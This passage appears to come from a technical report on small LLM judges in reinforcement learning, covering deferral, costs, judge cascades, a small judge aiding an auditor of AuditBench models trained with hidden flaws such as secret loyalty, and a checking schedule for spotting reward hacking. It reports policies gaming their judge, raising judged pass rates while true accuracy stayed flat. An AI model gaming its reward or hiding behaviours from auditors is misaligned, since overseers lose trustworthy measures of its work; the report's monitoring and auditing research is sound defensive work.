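Sending uncertain pairs to R1 clearly beat sending random ones on these fixed tests. The evidence that this produces better policies is weaker. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the policy won 28.1% of comparisons when trained with the small judge alone and 29.8% when 18% of pairs went to R1. But sending 6% of pairs at random lowered the result to 26.5%. A stronger judge should not make the policy worse, so differences of one or two points are probably noise.

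Cost limits which judge can handle the deferred cases. If a run produces 96,000 outputs and the small judge defers 10% of them, judging those with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $1,280 at the HealthBench price, while using Gemma 4 26B would cost about $4. It therefore makes sense to defer to a mid-sized judge during training and save the gold evaluator for checks.

Deferral does not protect well against reward hacking, because the policy can find mistakes that the judge makes confidently. Requiring several judges to agree may not catch these mistakes either. When Qwen3 policies trained on their own judgments of math answers, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A panel that required three judges to agree still accepted 55% of the resulting errors.

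### Specialist adapters and cascades of small judges

Several adapters can share one base model, so one option is to train a specialist adapter for each type of task. *Share the Judge, Learn the Deferral* (July 2026) tested this with 99,952 examples. Splitting them among eight specialists lowered accuracy by 10.05 points. The specialists had only about 12,500 examples each, on average, so they could not learn from what the tasks had in common. Accuracy recovered when the specialists started from a shared judge.

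*DecomposeRL*'s eight adapters worked well without that step, perhaps because each answered a narrow question. For general judging, it seems better to train one judge on all the data and then specialise it. *JudgePanel* (2026) proposes starting with a trained general judge, then collecting 200 to 500 human labels in the new field, generating reasoning that fits those labels, and training a LoRA adapter on that reasoning.

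*Share the Judge, Learn the Deferral* also built a cascade of 0.6B, 4B and 8B judges, which scored 89.40% on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1% for the best single 8B judge in the earlier comparison and 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges were trained separately, so training data may account for some of the lead, and the comparison can't show how much comes from deferral.

A cascade saves computation only if the smaller judges settle enough cases. Suppose none of the judges writes out reasoning, so the work per case is proportional to model size. If the 0.6B judge settles half the cases and the 4B judge settles half of the rest, the cascade uses an average of 0.6 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 4.6B parameters per case, 42% less than using the 8B judge for every case. If 90% of cases reach the 4B judge and 80% reach the 8B judge, the average is 10.6B, which is more than the 8B judge alone. An 8B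 judge that writes no reasoning is already fast, so a cascade is more useful when its last stage is a reasoning model or a paid service.

### A small judge as a tool for an auditor

In an *audit*, a strong model looks for hidden behaviour in another model by writing prompts, reading the answers and forming hypotheses. A small judge might help it find suspicious answers sooner. A June 2026 experiment tested this with Gemma 2 2B as the judge and Claude Sonnet as the auditor. The audited models came from Anthropic's AuditBench, a collection of 70B models trained to have specific flaws, such as inventing citations or being secretly loyal to someone.

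The Gemma judge was trained on 413 examples that Sonnet 4.5 had scored for signs of misalignment. On held-out examples, its scores correlated at 0.48 with Sonnet's. The auditor used the judge in every run, about seven times per audit. It almost always used it to score an answer it had just obtained with its own test, which confirmed existing hypotheses rather than searching for new ones.

In initial tests, the auditor's success rate rose from 48% to 60% when its instructions required it to consult the judge early. The overall advantage disappeared in a larger test with 25 runs per behaviour. The judge clearly helped with one behaviour from its training data that the auditor had struggled to identify. On another behaviour from its training data, which the auditor could already identify, the judge clearly hurt performance, apparently by drawing the auditor away from the right answer. It gave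 no clear benefit on two behaviours absent from its training data.

This pattern suggests that a small judge helps only with familiar behaviours that the auditor would otherwise miss, but the evidence is weak. With a success rate of about 32% and 25 runs in each condition, the difference between conditions is uncertain by about 26 percentage points in either direction. The experiment covered only seven behaviours, so one or two could fit the pattern by chance.

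The cost result is more reliable. Sonnet accounted for 97–99% of the cost of each audit, and the judge for at most 0.02%. The judge could therefore save money only by shortening Sonnet's investigations, but requiring its use lengthened them from about 40 rounds to 48 and raised the cost by 17%. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the judge replaces the expensive evaluator on tens of thousands of outputs.

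### A checking schedule for one node

The schedule below is for a GRPO run of 300 steps with 320 outputs per step, or 96,000 outputs in total. The label counts are a reasonable but untested starting point, based on the error calculations in this report.

| When | Gold labels | Which outputs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | Random outputs from the starting policy | Measure the judge's errors and set any deferral threshold |
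| Every 20 steps to step 100, then every 50 | 100 per check | Outputs for the same random held-out prompts each time | Track quality and the judge's bias |
| At the same checks | 50 per check | The highest-scoring recent training outputs, one per prompt | Look for reward hacking |
| After choosing a checkpoint | 500 | Outputs for prompts not used to choose it | Measure the final result |

The total is 2,350 gold labels, which cost about $313 at the HealthBench price for Claude Opus 4.6. That is about 2% of the cost of labelling every output, but three to four times the cost of renting the GPU for a run of this length that uses a program as the verifier.

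The early checks are close together because a policy can start exploiting a weak judge within the first 50 steps, as happened in Wang's experiments. If the judge's error rate is 15%, 100 random labels are enough to estimate its bias to within about 8 points. This is precise enough to detect the 22.5-point bias in the earlier example but not a small drift, so small changes need confirmation at the next check.

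The 50 high-scoring outputs can give a clearer warning of hacking. Suppose 15% of the starting policy's high-scoring outputs were bad. If that rate stayed the same, the chance of finding 15 or more bad outputs among 50 would be about 0.5% in any one check, and about 5% that it would happen at least once in nine checks. Finding 15 is therefore a good reason to pause the run. The threshold should depend on the starting rate, which can be estimated from the first 500 labels.

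The correction to the judge's average should use only gold labels from the random sample, because the high-scoring outputs were not chosen at random and would bias it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most correction methods assume the sampling doesn't depend on earlier results, although some newer ones allow it. The high-scoring outputs are better used to retrain the judge, mixed with a separate random sample as described earlier. The retrained judge can then rescore the outputs used for the correction, which already have gold labels, so measuring its errors on them requires no new labels.

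The final evaluation should keep all 500 labels, even though using fewer would save money. When Verma replaced the small search-agent evaluations described earlier with 500-question ones, the ranking of nearby checkpoints changed. If the trained and starting policies answer the same 500 prompts, the labels collected before training can serve as the baseline. If the small judge also scores 2,000 other outputs from the trained policy, the weighted correction narrows the 95% interval from ±4.4 to ±3.4 points, assuming that half the outputs are good and the judge's error rate is 15%.

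The gold evaluator should come from a different model family than the judge's teacher, and people should label about 50 of the first 500 outputs to validate it. Someone should read about 20 high-scoring outputs at each check, because a policy that exploits flaws in both models will get high scores from both.
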